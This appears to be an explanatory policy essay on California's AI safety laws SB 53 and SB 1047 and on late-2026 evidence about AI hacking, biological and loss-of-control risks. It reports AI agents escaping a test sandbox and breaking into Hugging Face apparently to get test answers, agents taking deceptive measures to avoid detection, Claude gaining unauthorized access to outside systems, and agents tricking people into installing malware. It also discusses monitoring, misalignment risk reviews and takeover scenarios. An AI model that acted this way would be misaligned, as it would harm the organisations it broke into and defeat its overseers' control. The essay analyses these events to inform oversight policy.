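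5. **Prioritize measures that have evidence behind them.** This recommendation is mostly about using evidence, not producing it. The authors wanted stronger defenses throughout society, for example among companies that sell the biological materials needed to make a weapon. The recommendation also partly corrects the 2024 condition, which had left out whether a policy would work. The three state laws regulate AI developers, so they do little for these wider defenses.

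6. **Help scientists reach a consensus.** The authors wanted a process that experts would consider legitimate and outsiders would trust. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, which the authors had mentioned as a possibility, but later that year Bommasani still knew of no established process for reaching consensus.

Most of the recommendations that became law are therefore about companies describing what they do. Those that would let outsiders check the descriptions have made much less progress, at least until the Illinois audits begin.

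### How do they compare with the fifteen objectives?

Casper and colleagues proposed fifteen regulatory objectives that would produce evidence. In February 2025 they compared seven jurisdictions and found that the European Union fully met nine of the objectives. The United States met one, because it had a government AI institute, and had proposed but not adopted two others. The comparison did not cover state laws.

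The table compares the objectives with the *Science* article and SB 53. The ratings are our judgment.

| Objective | *Science* article | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Government AI institutes | Supported | No |
| Registration of models | No | No |
| Basic information about each model | Partly | Yes |
| Risk assessments by the developer | Encouraged | Must describe them |
| Risk assessments by outsiders | Encouraged | Must disclose whether any took place |
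| Plans to reduce risk | Yes | Yes |
| Regular monitoring after release | Yes | No |
| Documentation of security measures | No | Partly |
| Records of computing power | No | No |
| Documentation of shutdown procedures | No | No |
| Access to the documents | Yes | Partly |
| Courts compare developers' records | No | No |
| Labels on AI-generated content | No | No (a separate California law covers this) |
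| Whistleblower protection | No | Employees only |
| Incident reports | Yes | Mostly after actual harm |

The *Science* authors supported about half of the list. They no longer mentioned the registry they had suggested in 2024. They also left out whistleblower protections, although several of them had just helped write a report for California that recommended such protections. This may be because the article is only three pages long. They also proposed measures that are not on the list, including stronger defenses in society and a process for reaching consensus. Casper and colleagues asked developers only to document any safe harbor they offer, while the *Science* authors wanted the law to provide one.

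Casper and colleagues suggested letting courts compare one developer's records with another's to expose careless companies, but no jurisdiction in the comparison allowed this. Under SB 53, the main risk for a careless company is action by the attorney general, who must first find out that something is wrong.

### What has SB 53 produced so far?

The law has been in force for almost a year. The public cannot see how many incidents companies have reported, because the reports are confidential and the first annual summary is not due until 2027. The safety frameworks are public, but it is hard to know how far the law is responsible for them, since the leading developers had already published similar documents voluntarily.

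SB 53 should at least make it harder for companies to abandon their promises quietly, because they have to publish any changes to their frameworks within 30 days, but it does not stop them from making the changes. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models came close to certain red lines.

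In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. A state official told a legislative hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Most people would expect an incident reporting law to cover such an event. KQED reported that it did not qualify because it caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, and because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

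The public learned about the attack because both companies chose to disclose it. OpenAI also let outside investigators in, but they could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May. They also had to agree not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Voluntary disclosure was incomplete. Reuters later linked OpenAI to an attack on a German website in May that the company had not disclosed.

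At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", a law whose purpose is to inform the government. ARI, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, had predicted this problem in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It noted that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so the state has to depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

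The people who designed "trust but verify" have reached a milder version of the same conclusion. In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), its guide to putting SB 53 into practice. Singer was the lead writer, Cuéllar was a co-author, and Song was one of the advisers. The writers call the law "a critical first step" but want California to strengthen the evaluation of AI models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can automate AI research. The questions they leave open include which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through the incident reports.

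Several of these authors helped develop the approach, so their criticism of it is more informative than their praise. One of them, Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, which gives him a new stake in the subject. The Carnegie report discloses this, unlike the 2024 statement.

California began to fill some of the gaps in 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register from 2029. But neither law requires developers to undergo audits, as Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. A California State Assembly analysis reports that technology trade associations opposed even the voluntary system in SB 813.

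Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the attack. In November, state officials, whose advisers included Alondra Nelson, recommended mandatory standards and outside oversight, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

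Policy is now developing partly as a defender of the 2025 article would want, with new evidence leading to stronger proposals. However, the evidence that changed officials' minds came mainly from incidents that SB 53 did not require anyone to report.

### Did the year's delay buy a better law?

SB 53 became law a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Wiener wrote both bills, and both dealt with catastrophic risk, so we can compare them fairly directly.

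| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes, redacted | Yes, redacted |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Must an incident cause harm? | No | Usually |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | No release, and no use beyond training and testing | No restriction |
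| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, or at least $10 million for a model at the threshold | $1 million |

SB 53 has some advantages. It leaves out the vague ban on releasing models with an "unreasonable risk". It requires a public report on each new model and regular information about internal use. It also has no minimum training cost, so a large company cannot avoid the law by training a dangerous model cheaply.

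But the legislature could have removed the ban and kept the rest of SB 1047. The audits and the faster, broader incident reports were among the parts most likely to produce evidence. For example, the attorney general could have demanded an auditor's full, unredacted report, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, but SB 53 gives the state no comparable power.

Chayes and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that evidence of some of the most serious risks, including help with weapons and loss of control, had grown since their March draft. So new evidence that AI was safer than people had feared can't explain the weaker law either.

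Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and he is probably right. The bill defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, for instance because a model had acted on its own in a way no user had requested. OpenAI could have argued that an attack on one company did not increase the risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage, but it would have had to argue this to the attorney general, who could then have asked for more information. We cannot know whether an audit would have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment beforehand.

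The best defense of the delay is that Newsom would not sign SB 1047, so the realistic alternative to SB 53 may have been no law at all. SB 53 won Anthropic's support, and the Carnegie authors credit it with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. Zoe Lofgren, who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, told Mission Local that she did not regret it.

This is a good reason to prefer SB 53 to nothing, but SB 1047 without its ban would have been better by the standard the academics set in 2025, which is how much useful evidence a policy produces. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the original bill would have moved state AI policy forward by about two years. That is about right for audits, at least, since California's would have begun in 2026 and those in Illinois begin in 2028.

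## Which of the feared risks now have evidence behind them?

In their 2025 *Science* article, Bommasani and his co-authors named four risks that had only partial evidence behind them: AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, loss of control and large-scale job losses. Wiener wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 mainly with the first three in mind. The evidence on hacking has since become strong, and real incidents have made loss of control much less hypothetical. The evidence on biological attacks is still mixed.

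### Hacking

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic gave access to selected organizations so they could secure their software first, and offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the work.

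The academics meant their blueprint for cases like this. Without one, Anthropic alone decided what counted as too dangerous and who would get access.

Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos' cyber capabilities, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on a range of tests and its release had not led to a catastrophe. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and pointed out that Anthropic had claimed a leap in two skills, finding flaws and exploiting them. An attacker needs both, but most available tests measure only exploitation.

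To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). The skeptics had some grounds for doubt, because some test results came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the tests, including CyberGym, from Dawn Song's group, had also become too easy, so a better model could not score much higher.

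Much of the measured jump came from newer, harder tests. One of them, ExploitGym, also from Song's group, contains 898 real flaws. It turns off some standard security protections, so a high score overstates what an attacker could do to a normally protected system. But Mythos Preview also did much better than earlier models on ExploitBench, which leaves those protections on.

The evidence about finding flaws is harder to interpret. Twenty-one notable organizations reported 142 percent more serious flaws in April than in an average month of 2025, and 262 percent more in May, but they were also spending far more on the search. May's total was 3.6 times the 2025 average, so if spending had quadrupled, each dollar would have found about a tenth fewer flaws than before. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell how much of the increase came from the extra spending.

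Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software whose maintainers had already scanned it with other AI tools. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers, although the model found no new classes of flaw. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview probably improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better distinguishing serious flaws from minor ones. That could still matter, because people have to check everything a model reports.

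Government testers reached a broadly similar view. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. In three of ten attempts, the model completed an entire simulated attack that no other model had completed. But as Quinn reported for the news site Digit, the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

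We can therefore be confident that the best models are much better at exploiting flaws than they were in 2024. We can be less sure how much more damage criminals will do with this ability. The commentator foxphilip, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, noted that the International AI Safety Report treated AI hacking as largely hypothetical in 2025 but described real cases by 2026, such as states using AI to partly automate attacks. Defenders have the same tools, and Mosk's results suggest that a head start helps them.

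### Biological attacks

The evidence of risk in biology is less clear than the Mythos results. AI clearly helped novices with tasks at a computer, but it did not clearly help them in the laboratory, and Anthropic still judges that its best models fall below its higher threshold for weapons. All of this evidence concerns what people or models can do in tests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 only that biological risks "may soon follow" those from hacking.

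The difference exists partly because hacking is much easier to study. Researchers can let a model attack hundreds of programs on isolated computers, see which attacks work and repeat the test with the next model. In biology, a laboratory trial with volunteers is far slower and harder to repeat, and no responsible researcher would test the final step of a biological attack. So the slower growth of evidence in biology does not show that the risk is smaller.

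Experts also disagree about what would count as evidence. The *Science* paper's example of a question without a known consensus is which evidence could credibly show that frontier models add to the risk of biological weapons. Until experts agree on this, even a clearly positive trial might not end the argument.

### Loss of control

"Loss of control" can mean that a developer temporarily fails to control its own system, or that humanity permanently loses the ability to control AI. The first has now happened, most clearly when OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face.

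Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, an account of a September 2026 panel discussion, reports that researchers were most worried by the behavior of hundreds of agents that had worked together over an extended period. Some appeared to sacrifice themselves for the common task. The agents also took deceptive measures, apparently because people might detect them. An investigation report quoted by MINT Research (2026) called this behavior "possible, sustained, and new".

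Anthropic had this problem too. At the end of July, it revealed that Claude had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during internal testing, according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. In September, the lead sponsors of several state AI laws called such behavior a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They also mentioned agents that had tried to trick people into installing malicious software.

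These incidents are better evidence than most earlier experiments because the outside systems were real and nobody had designed the situation to produce a break-in. They show that a leading developer can fail to contain its agents, but they don't show how often this happens.

They also don't show what the agents would do with more power. One interpretation is that OpenAI's agents were cheating on their test, as the boat-racing agent did, but with far more skill. A more worrying one is that training is producing systems that deceive people whenever deception helps them reach a goal. The company whose systems they entered suffers the same damage either way, but a later catastrophe is more likely if the second interpretation is right. The public evidence does not settle which is right.

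#### Why did METR judge the risk to be low?

Anthropic publishes its own estimates of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by the company's models at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, the company had raised its rating for high-stakes settings to "low".

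Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with the claims that the company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior. The company also thinks monitoring will probably limit the harm from a model that is misaligned only in certain situations. It acknowledges that it could be wrong, because its models might hide more or recognize tests more often than it believes, and their abilities and behavior might change suddenly as they grow.

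Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

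The review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The review calls the risk "low" because the models lack the ability to cause the harm. This cannot protect people from a more capable model, which every developer is trying to build, though good safeguards might. A legislator should therefore read the review as evidence about the models of July 2026, and expect a higher risk later unless the safeguards improve.

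#### Could AI speed up its own development?

Many people who worry about losing control of AI think the danger will grow quickly once AI can do most AI research. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR thought it probably could not carry out research projects of several weeks fully and reliably, partly because it sometimes misread detailed instructions and chose poor measures of success. But the tasks were not hard enough to show the model's limits.

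METR later received much more information from Anthropic. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Outsiders cannot easily check this judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, and publishing the details might even have increased the risk. But the removal keeps some of the best evidence on this question secret, which is awkward for anyone who wants evidence-based policy.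 METR added that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have produced agreement.

### Would this evidence have met the 2024 standard?

The academics asked for strong evidence only where a policy is "highly committal", so the evidence needed depends on the policy. Two bills in Congress show the range. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to shut down their systems. The Frontier Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the government suspend the development or use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to MINT Research.

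The table gives our judgment of the evidence for these and other measures.

| Measure | What has to be true | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers report escapes and break-ins, even without major harm | Such events happen, and voluntary disclosure is not enough | Strong |
| Give outside evaluators access before release | Developers may misjudge their own models | Strong, since METR doubted Anthropic's methods while accepting its conclusion |
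| Require the ability to shut systems down | Developers may need to stop a system quickly | Fairly strong |
| Delay the public release of a model with exceptional hacking ability | The model is a real advance, and defenders can use the time | Strong for the first part, moderate for the second |
| Block a model because it could help make biological weapons | The model gives real help to people who could not manage otherwise | Mixed |
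| Let the government suspend a model in an emergency | An emergency is possible, and there may be little time to legislate | Enough to create the power, but not to use it now |
| Stop all frontier development | Continuing is likely to cause a catastrophe | Mostly inference |

The first three measures arguably never needed a high standard of evidence. The fourth is the best example of a restriction that now has the kind of evidence the academics wanted. It binds a developer tightly, but only temporarily and only for a model with a measured ability.

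The emergency power is harder to classify. Creating it by law would be a large step, even if no government ever used it, but the most serious decision, whether to use the power, would wait until there was evidence about a particular model. The 2024 statement has no separate standards for creating a power and for using it, and such standards are most needed in this case.

The biggest gap is between a break-in at one company and a permanent loss of control everywhere. Skeptics can say that nobody has observed anything close to such a loss of control. Worried people can reply that only smaller failures would come before it, and that several have now occurred. Both statements are true, so more incidents of the same size will probably not resolve the disagreement.

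### Amodei and Castro

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) argued that the evidence now justifies binding rules. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 his company, Anthropic, could see that AI might someday escape human control or help people make biological weapons, but not what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law, he said, might have created useless paperwork and missed the real danger, so Anthropic supported transparency laws, hoping they would provide the evidence for better-targeted rules.

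By June 2026 he thought that time had come, mainly because of Mythos Preview. He compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed requiring developers to put them through technical tests and audits. The government would block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

Amodei started with light rules, named the evidence that changed his mind and then asked for stronger ones, which is close to what a supporter of the 2024 statement should want in principle. He was also right to expect trouble with AI that acts on its own, since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a month later.

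The comparison with airplanes works better for some risks than for others. Engineers understand fairly well how planes fail, and regulators can check a new design against that knowledge. Tests of AI hacking are good enough that Anthropic recognized the danger of Mythos Preview before releasing it, but METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk of misalignment. A rule that blocked models based on unreliable tests could approve a dangerous model or stop a harmless one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warned that evaluation methods were struggling to keep up with AI. Zoe Lofgren's complaint that developers had no standardized test for critical harm therefore still applies to loss of control, but much less to hacking.

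Amodei also has an interest in the outcome. Strict tests might cost a small rival more, relative to its size, than they cost Anthropic, but they could also block Anthropic's own products. A later draft bill from the company leaked, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found it stronger than the Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz was not sure the bill was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

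In September, Daniel Castro took nearly the opposite view in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and Castro replied that there was no empirical basis for any such number. He accepted that fraud, hacking and unexpected behavior by AI agents were real problems, and wanted serious investment in testing, monitoring and security. But he opposed slowing AI down over a scenario that nobody had shown to be likely.

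Castro listed the assumptions behind that scenario. An AI system would have to become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with human interests, and then get enough freedom and resources to act. People would have to fail to detect or contain it, and it would have to overcome every remaining obstacle. He thought researchers had demonstrated some of these steps in controlled settings, but saw little evidence that the whole sequence would happen.

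He is right about the whole sequence, and his objection to the number agrees with what Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024. But by September "controlled settings" understated the evidence, because the agents had got past their developer's containment to reach Hugging Face, which was not part of anyone's experiment. The steps are also not independent. A vastly more capable system would find it easier to obtain resources, avoid detection and overcome obstacles, so a long list of steps does not by itself make the outcome very unlikely.

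Castro compared the fear of AI with an earlier worry that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the planet. Physicists could answer that worry by pointing out that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying anything. Nobody has an equivalent argument about AI, so the comparison is less reassuring than Castro intended.

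His best point is that a more capable model might also be safer, because it could follow rules more reliably and help researchers find flaws. That may turn out to be true, but METR called the present risk low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Anyone who accepts this reason and also wants faster progress needs some confidence that safety will improve at least as quickly as capability, and METR found little support for that at Anthropic.

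Both men want tests, better security and preparation for AI hacking, but they disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a release. Neither the Mythos results nor the break-ins can settle that alone, because the answer also depends on how much one trusts the tests and the government.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) took a middle position. It recommended that policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent risks but still understand the existential threat. That advice was sensible when the two kinds of risk seemed separate. The incidents of 2026 make them harder to separate, because a break-in by uncontrolled agents is both an ordinary security problem for the victim and evidence about whether people can control AI.

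### What people close to the statement now say

Stanford HAI has become more worried since early 2025, when Li was telling governments to prefer science to science fiction. In September 2026, it introduced its panel on slowing AI by writing that the public now faced questions "once largely confined to research labs and science fiction", including whether humans could lose control of AI.

None of the three panelists had signed the 2024 statement. Diyi Yang, a computer scientist, said that researchers already knew models would exploit shortcuts to satisfy an objective, but that the scale and complexity of the coordination in the Hugging Face incident surprised her. Surya Ganguli, a physicist, argued that large groups of models may develop properties that no single model has, and that the science of these groups is only beginning. If he is right, tests of one model at a time, which make up most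 of the evidence on AI safety, may miss an important part of the danger.

Rob Reich, the political scientist who had warned in 2025 against dismissing safety concerns, was more troubled by what looked like deliberate deception. He saw "genuine cause for concern" because nobody has a mature science of how these models behave. The panelists' proposals included independent testing, more transparency and public oversight. They thought competition between companies and with China would make a simple pause difficult.

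Song went further than the panelists in July 2026, when she signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies warned that automated research could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a slowdown. The other signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Fortune (2026) called the list striking for an industry under such commercial pressure.

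The number of signatures is limited evidence of what the industry thinks, because 533 of the first 1,134 signatories worked at Anthropic and only 62 at Meta, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026). The site lists Song, one of the 62, as a vice president of AI research at Meta, whereas the 2024 statement did not show the company ties of several of its authors.

The copy also contains the comment Song added to her signature. She cited CyberGym and ExploitGym as evidence that AI agents can now discover and exploit real flaws in software, and noted that many researchers think AI may be improving itself within a few years. She called deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that society might never need. But she thought nobody could safely invent the tools for it during a crisis, so she wanted researchers to design and test them immediately.

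As in 2024, Song wanted any framework to be "evidence-based" and objected to arbitrary thresholds that fail to measure risk. She also warned, as the statement had, that a badly designed policy might do more harm than good. She added a distinction between building the capacity to slow AI down and deciding to use it. In her view, only the decision requires "great caution, rigorous evidence, and broad international consensus".

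This improves on the 2024 condition because it accounts for the time preparation takes. A government could start working now on ways to verify a slowdown, even if it thinks one will probably never be necessary. It also fits the evidence fairly well, since the incidents of 2026 support preparing to stop much more strongly than they support stopping.

The weak point of Song's proposal is its demand for broad international consensus. Bommasani found no established way for AI experts to reach consensus. If governments had to wait for experts and rival countries to agree, they might have the tools but be unable to use them in time. The proposal would work better if governments also agreed in advance on what evidence would be enough to act.
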